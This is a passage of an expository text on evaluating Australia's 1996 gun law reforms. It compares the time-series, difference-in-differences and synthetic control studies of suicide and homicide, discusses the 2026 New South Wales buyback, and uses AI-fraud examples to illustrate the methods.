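The 2016 study appeared in the medical journal JAMA and covered 1979 to 2013. Honest History's *Australia’s gun laws stopped mass shootings and reduced homicides, study finds* (2016), which summarises a newspaper report, gives the main results. Firearm deaths fell by about 3 percent a year before the reforms and 5 percent a year after them. Suicides and homicides by other means rose by 2.1 percent a year before the reforms and fell by 1.4 percent a year after them.

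The second finding supports the NFA in one way. If people who could no longer get a gun had turned to other methods, deaths by those methods should have risen, and they fell. But the fall also suggests that something besides the gun laws was reducing violent deaths in general, and it could have reduced gun deaths too.

Neill and Leigh had raised this difficulty in 2007, against Baker and McPhedran. If non-gun deaths rose after the NFA, a sceptic could blame substitution and say that the law had failed. If they fell, the sceptic could say that other causes were at work and that the law deserved no credit. In simplified form, their model of the problem is:

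Firearm deaths = a1 + b1·X + r1·G

Other deaths = a2 + b2·X + r2·G

X stands for everything else that affects violent death, such as unemployment, and G is 0 before the law and 1 after it. The law's effect on gun deaths is r1. Its effect on other deaths is r2, which is positive if people switch from guns to other methods. A fall in other deaths could come from an improvement in X with no switching, or from a larger improvement in X that outweighs some switching. Without a separate measure of X, we can't tell from the records which happened.

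Subtracting the second line from the first removes X only if b1 equals b2, meaning that social conditions affect both kinds of death equally. Even then, the subtraction leaves r1 − r2, while the law's effect on total deaths is r1 + r2. If a law prevents 100 gun deaths and 40 of those people die by another method, it saves 60 lives, but the subtraction gives 140.

Gary Kleck, an American criminologist, relied on a comparison of this kind in *Did Australia's Ban on Semiauto Firearms Really Reduce Violence?* (2018). He wrote that deaths without guns had declined "every bit as much" as deaths with them, so something other than gun control was responsible. His claim is true of the change in trend, but not of the yearly fall after the reforms. Deaths without guns went from rising 2.1 percent a year to falling 1.4 percent, an improvement of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2 points for gun deaths.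 But after the reforms, gun deaths fell 5 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent for other deaths.

His argument also works only if both kinds of death responded to the same causes, and one study of suicide suggests that they did not. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts* (Spittal, Pirkis and colleagues, 2012) found 860 fewer suicides in 2007 than in 1997. A drop in car exhaust deaths accounted for 461 of these. New cars had to meet stricter emission limits from 1986, and limits tightened again between 1997 and 1999, so exhaust became less deadly as old cars left the road. Tighter emission limits would not reduce firearm suicide. A good part of the fall in other suicides is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to gun deaths without the NFA.

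Spittal and colleagues also found some support for the sceptics, because firearm suicide attempts had begun to decline before the buyback started. They still thought reduced access to guns was the most plausible explanation for the overall decline.

Kleck also argued that if the NFA worked by leaving fewer people with guns, ownership should have fallen faster after it. Surveys found guns in 20.1 percent of households in 1989, 16.0 percent in 1992, 8.7 percent in 2000 and 6.2 percent in 2005. Kleck drew a straight line through the first two figures, which predicts 4.4 percent for 2000. The real figure was about twice that, so he concluded that the NFA had, if anything, slowed the decline.

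But his line reaches zero in 2003, so it has the same fault as the homicide forecast that Neill and Leigh criticised. If ownership had instead kept falling by the same percentage each year as it did from 1989 to 1992, it would have been 8.7 percent in 2000, exactly what the survey found, and about 6.0 percent in 2005. This calculation removes his evidence of a slowdown but gives no sign that the NFA sped up the decline. Two surveys before the law are weak evidence for either reading.

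Kleck also objected that the 2016 study controlled for no other influence on violence, and that readers would take it as proof that the laws had worked, even though the researchers admit in its last sentence that they could not tell. The publicity supports his second objection, since Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform no mass shootings, declining firearm deaths* included the statement that "the data says lives have been saved". Kleck makes the opposite mistake in his own summary, where he states that the NFA did not reduce homicide or suicide. His argument shows at most that nobody had demonstrated that it did.

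In *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms halted mass shootings for 22 years*, Chapman and Alpers (2018) focused their reply on mass shootings, which need a different kind of test. They argued that comparisons with other countries are unreliable because laws and cultures differ, and that the most defensible approach was to compare trends within Australia before and after the reforms. Even if that is the best approach available, it may not be good enough to show that the laws caused the change.

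### Which objections hold up

Neill and Leigh were right that the starting year matters, but their choice is no more reliable than 1979. Starting later can reverse their result. A straight line through the rates for 1987 to 1996, the years after the break that Lee and Suardi found, predicts an average firearm suicide rate of about 1.48 for 1997 to 2004. The actual rate was 1.23, so the NFA would have prevented about 50 suicides a year instead of 247. The same method predicts a firearm homicide rate of 0.23, below the actual 0.27, which would mean that the reforms led to more firearm homicides. Lee and Suardi suggest that researchers may have started in 1979 because the official categories for causes of death changed that year. A record from 1915 has more data but includes two world wars and a depression, and a record from 1987 covers only the period when the rate was falling. Researchers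 can defend any of these choices, so a single estimate from one starting year deserves little confidence.

In *Less than zero*, Quiggin (2006) saw no reason to compare deaths after the law with an unexplained trend rather than a steady rate. Compared with firearm suicide staying at its 1996 level, there were about 175 fewer deaths a year. He was right that assuming the trend would continue needs justifying, but so does assuming a steady rate, which is not obviously the better guess after nine years of decline. For homicide, it is also unclear which steady rate to use, since the 1996 rate includes the Port Arthur deaths.

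The resurrection problem is a fault, and logarithms are the better choice for a low rate that is still falling. Over eight years, they change the answer less than the dispute about them would suggest. With the 1979 start, they raise the estimate for firearm suicide from 125 fewer deaths a year to 142. The difference is larger when the decline is steep. If the line from 1987 falls by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, the estimated number of suicides prevented rises from about 50 a year to about 95.

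The strongest objection is that a result that is "not significant" does not show "no effect". It applies to Baker and McPhedran's conclusion on homicide and to Lee and Suardi's statement that the buyback had brought no tangible reduction in deaths. Hemenway illustrates the mistake with a trial of glucosamine, an arthritis supplement. Patients who took it lost 13 micrometres of cartilage space in the knee, while those on a placebo lost 166. The trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant, and headlines announced that the supplement did not work. Gun homicides are similarly hard to judge because Australia had only about 50 a year after the reforms. The forecasts in Neill and Leigh's table imply that the NFA prevented between 2 and 36 a year. The higher figure would be a 40 percent cut, so the records are compatible with a large effect on homicide and with none.

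McPhedran and Baker's rule of assuming no effect until the evidence is convincing does not solve this problem. The rule may be a sensible default when a test had a good chance of detecting the effect, but when the test had little chance, following it means keeping the researcher's initial assumption.

The evidence is better for firearm suicide. The actual rate was below every forecast in the table, and also below the much lower forecast that starts in 1987, so something probably changed after 1996. Without a control group, these national records cannot show how much of that change came from the NFA.

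## Can other outcomes or regions inside the country serve as controls?

Several researchers looked for controls within Australia. Some used outcomes that the National Firearms Agreement (NFA) should not have affected, such as deaths that did not involve guns. Others compared states where people surrendered many guns with states where they surrendered few.

Nearly all of them used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group:

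Effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

The earlier comparison of cloned-voice fraud in two neighbouring countries worked this way.

The comparison requires parallel trends, meaning that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, because a constant gap between them cancels out. Nobody can observe how the groups would have changed without the law, so analysts usually check whether they moved together before it. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but a new cause can still affect one group and not the other later.

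### Armed robbery and its two controls

Taylor and Li (2015), in *Do fewer guns lead to less crime?*, applied the method to crimes that Australian police recorded from 1993 to 2010. They expected the NFA to reduce armed robbery and attempted murder. They chose sexual assault and unarmed robbery as control outcomes, assuming that gun laws would barely affect either. The table gives average yearly rates per 10,000 people.

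| Crime | Before 1999 | From 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robbery | 2.988 | 3.069 | +0.081 |
| Sexual assault | 7.279 | 8.775 | +1.496 |
| Unarmed robbery | 4.357 | 4.374 | +0.017 |

With sexual assault as the control, the estimated effect is 0.081 − 1.496, or about 1.4 fewer armed robberies per 10,000 people. With unarmed robbery as the control, it is 0.081 − 0.017, a tiny increase. After Taylor and Li adjusted for unemployment, policing, imprisonment and the share of young people, armed robbery still fell by about 1.5 per 10,000 people relative to sexual assault and showed no significant change relative to unarmed robbery.

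Taylor and Li preferred sexual assault as the control, partly because robbers without guns might switch to unarmed robbery. But switching would raise unarmed robbery and lower armed robbery, making the law look more effective than it was, so it would not explain why the estimate with unarmed robbery as the control was close to zero. Two of their other suggestions could explain that. Robbers who had committed both kinds of crime may have stopped altogether, or police may have begun to record some unarmed robberies as thefts or assaults. Either would lower the number of recorded unarmed robberies and hide a real effect, though Taylor and Li had no direct evidence of either.

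Sexual assault is also a flawed control because recorded cases depend on how many victims go to the police, and a change in reporting could happen without any change in robbery. Taylor and Li acknowledge that they had data for only a few years before the law, so they could not check the parallel trends properly. They also chose 1999 after seeing in a graph that armed robbery began to fall a year or two after 1997. Choosing the year this way makes an effect easier to find, although 1998 gave similar results.

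The attempted murder estimate shows how badly a control can fail when its level is very different from the outcome's. Attempted murders ran at 0.19 per 10,000 people before 1999. If the rate had risen by the same absolute amount as the rate of sexual assaults, it would have reached about 1.69, a nearly ninefold increase that nobody would have forecast. The estimated reduction, about 1.5, is several times larger than the whole rate before the law. Taylor and Li describe it as a cut of more than 70 percent, but the calculation they used for armed robbery gives more than 900 percent.

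Comparing percentage changes makes more sense here. Sexual assault rose by 21 percent and armed robbery by 3 percent, which implies about 15 percent fewer armed robberies than expected, rather than nearly a third fewer. When Taylor and Li rescaled all the crimes to a common spread, they still found reductions relative to sexual assault but none relative to unarmed robbery, so the result depends on which crime is used as the control.

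### Deaths with and without guns

*The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (Gilmour and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the yearly change in deaths by firearm had improved by more than the yearly change in deaths by other means.

They found no additional effect of the NFA on gun deaths. For suicide, the difference between the trends was significant only among men, whose gun suicide trend had worsened relative to the control. That doesn't mean more men were shooting themselves, and Karen Kaplan (2018) notes in *Why Australia's famed gun control laws probably wouldn't reduce shooting deaths*, a Los Angeles Times report on the study, that gun suicides kept falling after 1997.

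The 2016 JAMA figures show how a falling rate can produce such a result. After the reforms, the yearly trend improved by 2 percentage points for gun deaths and by 3.5 for other violent deaths, so subtracting the second from the first makes the law look harmful by 1.5 points a year. That estimate is right only if the trend in gun deaths would also have improved by 3.5 points without the law, to a fall of 6.5 percent a year.

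Gilmour and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1998 as the starting year of the NFA and with different starting years for the data, and the results barely changed. This helps answer the complaint that the results depend on the choice of dates, but it does not test whether deaths not involving guns are a good control.

*A critical Response to "How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality"* (2025) calls this the most methodologically valid study of the NFA to date, because the control accounts for social and economic influences on suicide and homicide. But it accounts only for influences that change gun and non-gun deaths equally, and there is good reason to doubt that they did. *Method-Specific Suicide Mortality Trends in Australian Men from 1978 to 2017* (Martínez-Rives, Dhungel and colleagues, 2021), which Gilmour also worked on, found that suicide by hanging increased in all six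 states while gun suicide declined. In New South Wales, its estimates imply that suicide by hanging rose by about 2.6 percent a year while gun suicide fell by nearly 5 percent a year.

A study of changes in slope can compare trends with different slopes, but the causes of those trends matter. Spittal and colleagues found that suicide deaths by hanging and car exhaust fell mainly because fewer attempts were fatal, while gun suicides fell because there were fewer attempts. It would be a coincidence if two declines with such different causes had changed pace by the same amount in 1997.

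### Which way the errors push

Suppose a law prevents 100 gun deaths a year in a country that had 400 gun deaths and 400 deaths by other methods. The figures are invented, and the law's real effect on gun deaths is the same in every row.

| What else happens | Gun deaths after | Other deaths after | Estimated effect | Lives the law saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 400 | −100 | 100 |
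| Better prevention cuts both kinds by 50 | 250 | 350 | −100 | 100 |
| Better prevention cuts only other deaths, by 50 | 300 | 350 | −50 | 100 |
| Better prevention cuts only gun deaths, by 50 | 250 | 400 | −150 | 100 |
| 30 people switch from guns to other methods | 300 | 430 | −130 | 70 |
| The law also prevents 20 other deaths | 300 | 380 | −80 | 120 |

Prevention that reduces deaths with and without guns equally doesn't bias the estimate, because the method is designed to remove shared effects. If prevention mainly reduces deaths without guns, the method underestimates the law's effect. If people switch from guns to other methods, it overestimates the effect, as happened in Neill and Leigh's model.

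Gilmour's team suggested that a national youth suicide programme from 1995 and an adult one from 2001 may have helped reduce suicide. If these programmes reached people at risk of hanging more than they reached gun owners, the study would understate the effect of the NFA. The team also thought that gun policies Australia adopted in 1991 had probably done more than the NFA. If so, Hemenway's objection applies here too, because earlier gun control may have caused part of the decline.

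Evidence from Canada shows that switching is a real possibility. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) used the same design to study laws of 1991, 1994 and 2001 that introduced screening, licensing and training. Among men aged 45 to 59, gun suicide fell after the first two laws, but hanging increased and total suicide hardly changed. In Australia, *The effect of gun buy-back law reform on homicides and suicides* (Duenow, 2023) found substantial reductions in gun deaths and some evidence of switching.

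An AI law would raise the same difficulty. To test whether a labelling rule reduces cloned-voice fraud, an analyst might use ordinary phone fraud as the control. If fraudsters switched from cloned voices to ordinary calls, ordinary fraud would rise and make the rule look more effective than it is. A bank's new checks might also stop ordinary fraud more often than cloned-voice fraud, which would lower the control and make the rule look ineffective.

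Handgun deaths offer a closer comparison in the Australian case, because the NFA dealt mainly with rifles and shotguns. Leigh and Neill's *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010) compares deaths in 1990–95 with those in 1998–2003. Suicides with rifles and shotguns fell from 1,891 to 998, while handgun suicides rose from 118 to 153. Even if switching explained all the additional handgun suicides, they would offset only 4 percent of the fall. Rifle and shotgun homicides fell by 130 and handgun homicides rose by 30, so switching between guns could matter more for homicide. The comparison does not measure switching to hanging, and officials did not record the type of gun in many cases. Still, the fall was concentrated among the guns that the NFA restricted, as we would expect if the NFA caused it.

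### States that gave up more guns

Leigh and Neill's study mainly compares states. Every state adopted the NFA, but owners surrendered far more guns in some states than in others. If the buyback saved lives, gun deaths should have fallen most in the states where it removed the most guns.

| State or territory | Guns surrendered per 100,000 people | Households with a gun, 1989–92 surveys |
|---|---|---|
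| Australian Capital Territory | 1,698 | no figure |
| New South Wales | 2,482 | 13% |
| Western Australia | 2,869 | 21% |
| Queensland | 3,856 | 21% |
| South Australia | 4,375 | 21% |
| Victoria | 4,512 | 15% |
| Northern Territory | 5,069 | 18% |
| Tasmania | 7,302 | 44% |

Their simplest model is:

Change in a state's death rate = a + b × guns surrendered per person + error

The term a is the change that all the states shared, and b is the additional change for each gun surrendered. A national recession or suicide-prevention programme that affected every state equally would be included in a, so it would not be counted as an effect of the law. This is a clear improvement on projecting the national record, but a also includes any effect of the NFA that was the same in every state.

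They subtracted each state's average rate for 1990–95 from its average for 1998–2003, which leaves out both the massacre and the buyback. Surrendering 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, roughly the national figure, reduced gun suicide by 1.9 deaths per 100,000, or 74 percent, which would be 376 fewer deaths a year in a population of 20 million. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 33 percent fall to one of more than 100 percent, which is impossible. A second model used yearly figures for each state from 1968 to 2006 and gave falls of 45 to 78 percent, depending on the adjustments. The "almost 80 percent" in the paper's summary is therefore at the upper end of the estimates.

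In the first model, gun homicide falls by an estimated 36 percent, or 31 deaths a year, but the interval runs from 172 fewer deaths to 110 more. The yearly model gives larger effects, partly because it includes the 35 Port Arthur deaths in Tasmania's record before the law, and Tasmania surrendered the most guns. When Leigh and Neill allowed separately for the year of those deaths, the estimate shrank by nearly 40 percent in one version and by over 90 percent in another, and it was no longer statistically significant.

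### Was the buyback rate unrelated to other causes?

The comparison is valid only if nothing else made gun deaths fall faster in states that surrendered more guns. The number of guns surrendered depended on how many banned guns people owned and how many owners complied. Leigh and Neill found that earlier gun ownership explained most of the variation between states, and argued that ownership reflected long-standing habits, industries and laws. Compliance is more worrying, with rough estimates of 50 percent in New South Wales and Queensland, 70 percent in Victoria and 90 percent in Tasmania. If Tasmanians complied more because the massacre had changed their attitude to guns, that change could also have reduced deaths directly.

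A similar study of the EU AI Act might compare member states that hire different numbers of inspectors. Governments that expect more trouble may hire more inspectors, so the analyst would have to separate the effect of the inspectors from the effect of whatever led governments to hire them.

Leigh and Neill accounted for the fall in gun deaths that was already under way, contrary to an objection Kaplan reports. They gave each state its own trend and let those trends change slope in 1988, when the decline seems to have begun. With these trends included, the estimate for suicide got larger.

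A related objection, that gun suicide may have fallen for some reason unconnected with the NFA, is harder to answer. If it halved everywhere, the rate would fall by 2.5 per 100,000 people in a state that started at 5, but by only 1 in a state that started at 2. States where guns accounted for more of the suicides also surrendered more guns, so the difference would appear in the model as an effect of the buyback. Adjusting for state trends accounts for such a decline if it began in 1988, but not if it began around 1997.

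Australia also has only eight states and territories, and Tasmania, with under half a million people, counts as much as New South Wales in the simple model. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* warns that even 50 US states give researchers limited statistical power. With so few places, the usual methods also tend to find significant effects too often. Every state surrendered some guns, so the estimate for the whole buyback depends on extending a line beyond the data.

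Leigh and Neill questioned whether removing a fifth of the guns could cut gun suicide by three quarters. They thought the most likely explanation was that the states with the most guns, such as Tasmania and Queensland, had also had the weakest laws and had to tighten them most. If so, their estimate would include the effects of the licensing and storage rules as well as the buyback.

A region that already has a similar policy is a flawed control if the national policy affects it too. Victoria had tightened its gun laws around 1988, and a 2004 study by Ozanne-Smith and colleagues compared it with the rest of Australia after 1997. Gun deaths fell faster in the other states from 1997 to 2000, which the researchers took as evidence that the National Firearms Agreement (NFA) worked. But Victorians surrendered more than 207,000 guns under the NFA, so Victoria was not unaffected by it. If the NFA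 saved lives there, the comparison understates its effect elsewhere.

Leigh and Neill could not establish how many lives the buyback saved in total. Their simple model estimates 28 fewer suicides a year by all methods, with an interval from 1,230 fewer to 1,173 more. Gun suicides were only about a fifth of the total, so ordinary variation in other suicides can hide even a large change in them. The timing offers some evidence against people switching to other methods. Suicide by other means rose in the late 1990s, and Baker and McPhedran had thought this might be substitution, but the rise was mainly in the states that had surrendered the fewest guns. Suicide by other means did rise in the high-surrender states several years later, by more than gun suicide had fallen. Leigh and Neill doubted that people would wait six years to switch, and suspected that the rise reflected a change in how officials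 classified deaths after 2002.

In their review *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, Ramchand and Saunders judge that the strongest evidence is consistent with the agreement having reduced firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but they note that all three were already declining. Comparing states gives stronger evidence that the agreement reduced firearm suicides than the national record does, although the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

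### The buyback after the Bondi attack

Taylor and Li wished for a country whose states had adopted a gun law at different times. Australia is now closer to being one. On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. In January the federal government passed laws for a new buyback, but this time most states stayed out.

New South Wales joined in August 2026, and Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026) reported later that month that the Australian Capital Territory would follow. The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026) reported that Queensland, Victoria, South Australia and the Northern Territory had declined to join by early November. Western Australia had run its own buyback in 2024, and Tasmania was pursuing a separate scheme. These positions had not changed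 by 1 December.

New South Wales began collecting guns on 2 November. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reports that the state will limit most licence holders to four guns, and farmers and sporting shooters to ten, and that owners could return up to 274,000 guns. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that 1,949 guns were surrendered in the first month, with applications for another 8,946. Together these are about 4 percent of the 274,000.

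Researchers can now compare New South Wales with states that have no buyback, over the same months and using the same national death records. Queensland is an obvious candidate because it and New South Wales each have more than 1.1 million registered guns. A national event, such as a recession, would affect both states, so subtracting one state's change in deaths from the other's would remove its effect. The 1996 buyback covered every state, so Leigh and Neill had to compare states with higher and lower buyback rates.

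Timing also varies a little inside New South Wales. Six police stations accepted guns from 2 November, and 34 more were due to start on 1 December. Crosby (2026) reported in *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* that owners in Armidale, Tamworth, Moree and Inverell would have to wait until January. A two-month gap is too short to produce a detectable difference in deaths, but it could show whether local access affects how many guns people hand in.

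The open border with Queensland is a more serious problem. Leigh and Neill saw an advantage in the 1996 scheme because owners could not cross a state line to buy a replacement. Now an owner who is over the limit could sell the extra guns to a buyer in Queensland. If those guns led to more deaths there, New South Wales would look better by comparison and the estimate would be too high. Guns smuggled into New South Wales from other states reduce the real benefit of its scheme, so even an accurate estimate would understate what a national buyback could do.

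New South Wales also chose to join, after an attack in its largest city. The state gave its firearms registry A$43 million to improve intelligence, and police there may have made other changes that Queensland and Victoria did not. The 15 deaths at Bondi will raise the state's last figure for gun homicide before the buyback, as Port Arthur did for Tasmania, so the rate will almost certainly fall in 2026 whatever effect the buyback has. An analyst would need to leave those deaths out, or at least show the results with and without them.

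Any effect on suicide may also be small. The 1996 buyback nearly halved the share of households with a gun, but under a limit of four, every licensed owner can still have one. If gun suicide were still at its 2006 national rate of 0.8 per 100,000, New South Wales would have roughly 70 such deaths a year, and that number would typically vary by about 8 from chance alone. Preventing one in ten of these deaths would be worthwhile, but it would take many years of data to distinguish that effect from chance.

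## Can a comparison country be built out of several others?

New South Wales and Queensland are similar enough to compare directly, but Australia as a whole had no such close match in 1996. New Zealand was the nearest candidate, but Ramchand and Saunders consider it a limited comparison because it is much smaller and had different gun laws. When there is no single good match, synthetic control averages several imperfect ones. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of conflict in Spain's Basque Country, and Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used it in 2010 to evaluate California's tobacco control programme.

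### How the weights work

Suppose one country starts requiring labels on synthetic audio, and two others, A and B, do not. The figures below are invented and show cases of cloned-voice fraud per 100,000 people.

| | Country A | Country B | Two-thirds A, one-third B | Country with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the law | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| One year before | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| One year after | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

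A mixture of A and B matches the treated country exactly in both years before the law, though neither looks much like it alone. The mixture serves as the counterfactual. It had 5 cases in the year after the law and the treated country had 3, so the estimated effect is 2 fewer cases.

With J donors, the synthetic country in year t is:

Synthetic(t) = w1·Y1(t) + w2·Y2(t) + … + wJ·YJ(t)

Y1(t) is the outcome in the first donor, and w1 is that donor's weight. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. A computer searches for the set of weights that makes this quantity as small as possible:

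v1·(X1 − S1)² + v2·(X2 − S2)² + …

Each X is a characteristic of the treated country before the law, such as its rate of gun deaths in 1987, and each S is the weighted average of the same characteristic among the donors. The v terms set how much each characteristic counts. Analysts usually let the program choose them too, so that the synthetic country follows the real one as closely as possible before the law. The estimated effect in each year after the law is the real outcome minus the synthetic one.

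The rules on the weights keep the synthetic country within the range of real ones. They also tend to give most donor countries a weight of zero, so a reader can see which few the comparison depends on.

A good match over many years is valuable for a reason that goes back to Neill and Leigh's model of gun deaths. Suppose each country's outcome follows this pattern:

Yj(t) = d(t) + sj·f(t) + ej(t)

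Here d(t) is whatever affects every country equally, f(t) is a common influence such as unemployment, sj is country j's sensitivity to it, and ej(t) is random variation. Difference-in-differences removes d(t), but it removes f(t) only if the affected and unaffected groups are equally sensitive to it. Synthetic control can remove f(t) even when every donor's sensitivity differs from the treated country's, provided the weighted average of the donors' sensitivities equals the treated country's. We can't observe the sensitivities, but if a weighted average of donors tracks the treated country through a long run of booms and slumps, its sensitivity is probably close to the treated country's.

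### How unusual is the gap?

Even without any law, the two lines would drift apart somewhat after the matching period, so analysts usually run placebo tests to estimate how much drift is normal. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, reviewed 17 synthetic control studies of gun laws and found that 16 used placebo tests.

The analyst pretends that one of the donors passed the law, builds a synthetic version of that country from the remaining donors, and measures the gap between the two after the law's date. The analyst repeats this for every donor. Because none of them passed the law, their gaps show how large a gap can be without it.

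Some countries are hard to match in any period, and their large gaps say little. To allow for this, the analyst divides each country's error after the law by its error before it:

Error = square root of the average squared yearly gap

Error ratio = error after the law ÷ error before the law

If a country's synthetic version was typically off by 0.1 before the law and 0.5 afterwards, the ratio of the later error to the earlier one is 5. For a country that was harder to match, with typical errors of 1.0 before and 1.5 afterwards, the ratio is only 1.5, although the later error is three times as large as the first country's.

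The p-value is the share of all countries, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated country's. With J donors there are J + 1 countries, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1). An analyst needs at least 19 donors to reach 0.05. If only ten comparable countries lacked an AI law, the p-value could not fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the law had eliminated the harm.

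A small p-value means that something unusual happened in the treated country after the law, but the cause could be another event there at the same time. Duenow and Connelly summarise a 2021 study by Ferrazares and colleagues that applied synthetic control to 38 local gun buybacks in the United States. At the 5 percent level, chance alone should have produced about two significant results in the first year. There were nine, made up of seven increases in gun crime and two decreases. The decreases were no longer significant once the researchers added a second year of data. Buybacks seem unlikely to have raised gun crime in so many places. Unrelated local events are a more likely explanation, and the placebo tests did not screen them out.

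### Synthetic Australia

Duenow and Connelly built a separate synthetic Australia for gun homicide, non-gun homicide, gun suicide and non-gun suicide. They started with the 37 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and dropped seven with weaker death records, including Mexico, Poland and South Korea. That left Australia and 29 possible donors. The data start in 1980, and the main analysis stops in 2003, when a second buyback, aimed at handguns, began.

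For gun homicide, they matched Australia's rates in 1980, 1987 and 1995, together with average levels of alcohol use disorders and mental disorders in the early 1990s. For gun suicide, they matched the rates in the same three years, together with alcohol use disorders, anxiety and depression. The table gives the results, with gaps in deaths per 100,000 people. A negative gap means fewer deaths in Australia than in its synthetic version.

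| Cause of death | Main donors | Average gap, 1997–2003 | Gap in 2003 | Donors with a larger error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicide | Spain 81.5%, Chile 18.4%, USA 0.1% | −0.135 | −0.272 | None |
| Gun suicide | Denmark 41.2%, Norway 32.3%, Greece 26.0% | −0.299 | −0.434 | None |
| Other homicide | Greece 33.0%, New Zealand 30.4%, Sweden 27.3% | +0.168 | +0.255 | 4 |
| Other suicide | New Zealand 72.6%, Greece 17.6%, Sweden 9.1% | +0.521 | −0.014 | 3 |

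Duenow and Connelly convert the gaps in gun deaths into 35 homicides and 77 suicides prevented each year, using a recent population of 25.7 million. With a population of 20 million, which is closer to the number at the time, the estimates fall to 27 and 60.

Based on the published yearly rates, synthetic Australia's gun homicide rate was typically off by about 0.009 before the law and 0.162 after it, an error ratio of 18. For gun suicide, the errors were about 0.056 and 0.321, a ratio of 5.7. Australia had the largest ratio of the 30 countries in both cases, so each p-value is 1/30, or about 0.03. For deaths by other means, the p-values are about 0.17 for homicide and 0.13 for suicide.

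The estimate for gun suicide is much smaller than most of those from Australian data alone, which ran as high as 376 fewer suicides a year in the comparison of states. It is smaller because gun suicide also fell in the donor countries. The rate in synthetic Australia fell from 1.92 to 1.37 between 1996 and 2003 without any NFA, while the real rate fell from 1.90 to 0.93. On these figures, a little over half of Australia's decline would have happened anyway. This estimate is more believable than any single extension of the Australian trend, because it is based on other countries' later records and the analyst does not have to choose between a straight line and a curve.

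The result for gun homicide depends more on the donors. From 1996 to 2003, real gun homicide fell by 0.185, while synthetic gun homicide rose by 0.089 after falling for the previous 16 years. That rise accounts for about a third of the gap in 2003. The estimated effect would have been smaller if the donors' rates had stopped falling, and might have been close to zero if they had kept falling at the old pace.

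### Did people switch to other methods?

Duenow and Connelly see some evidence that other means replaced guns, because deaths by other means were higher in Australia than in the synthetic country after the law. They describe this evidence as weaker than their findings on guns, and the yearly figures are another reason for caution.

Australia's rate of homicide without guns barely changed, from 1.364 in 1996 to 1.399 in 2003. A gap opened between Australia and the synthetic control because the synthetic rate fell by 16 percent. That gap is evidence that killers switched from guns to other methods only if Australia's rate would otherwise have fallen as it did in the synthetic control, which is mostly Greece, New Zealand and Sweden.

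The gaps are also too large for switching alone to explain. If every person who would have killed with a gun had used a knife instead, the rise in other homicides would equal the fall in gun homicides. But the average rise is 0.168 and the average fall is 0.135. The mismatch is larger for suicide, with a rise of 0.521 and a fall of 0.299. Either something else raised deaths by other means in Australia, or the donor countries were a poor basis for estimating them.

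The NFA's estimated effect on total suicide depends on the years examined. The gap in suicide by other means reached 0.94 in 1998 and had disappeared by 2003, while the gap in gun suicide kept growing. The average for all seven years shows no reduction in total suicide, but 2003 alone shows about 0.45 fewer suicides per 100,000, or 90 people a year. Duenow and Connelly call the long-run effect ambiguous.

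### The same method with a different answer

In 2019 Bartos, McCleary, Mazerolle and Luengen published an earlier synthetic control study of the NFA. They used deaths registered with the World Health Organization from 1967 to 2007 and 28 donor countries. They examined all homicides and all suicides together, whatever the method, with motor vehicle deaths as a control outcome.

They found a large reduction in homicide, no clear effect on suicide and no effect on road deaths. Ramchand and Saunders report the homicide result both as a rate 25 percent below the synthetic country's and as a fall about 50 percent larger than expected. Both figures hold if homicide fell by about a half in Australia and by about a third in the synthetic country. Australia's rate would then be about 50 percent of its earlier level and the synthetic country's about 67 percent, which puts Australia's about 25 percent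 lower.

| | Bartos and colleagues | Duenow and Connelly |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1967–2007 | 1980–2003 |
| Death records | Registered deaths, with gaps filled by imputation | Modelled estimates that correct for miscoded deaths |
| Donors | 28 countries | 29 OECD countries |
| What they matched | Past homicide or suicide rates | Rates in selected years, plus measures of mental health and substance use |
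| Homicide | Large fall overall | Fall in gun homicide, no net fall overall |
| Suicide | No clear effect overall | Fall in gun suicide, unclear effect overall |

The results for suicide are compatible. Australia's suicide rate in 1996 was about 13.2 per 100,000 in Duenow and Connelly's data, so a fall of 0.299 in gun suicide is only about 2 percent of the total, and a study of all suicides could easily miss it. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that Bartos and his co-authors gave a different explanation, that the buyback covered only military-style rifles and shotguns. That explanation is not convincing, because Leigh and Neill's counts show that Australians who shot themselves mostly used rifles and shotguns.

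The results for homicide conflict. Duenow and Connelly also applied their method to all homicides together and found no net reduction. Their separate figures for gun and other homicides lead to the same conclusion, since they add up to a real rate of 1.673 in 2003 and a synthetic rate of 1.690.

The most likely cause of the disagreement is the Australian death records. In the WHO database that Bartos and his co-authors used, Australia's homicide rate drops to 0.78 per 100,000 in 2004. The WHO's newer estimates put it at 1.28, a difference of about 100 homicides that year. Ramchand and Saunders cite Chapman, Alpers and Jones, who attributed the low counts in the three years before 2006 to a change in data collection that moved some homicides into other categories, mostly accidental shootings. No choice of donors can correct for this, because the change affected only Australia, so synthetic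 control is as vulnerable to it as an interrupted time series.

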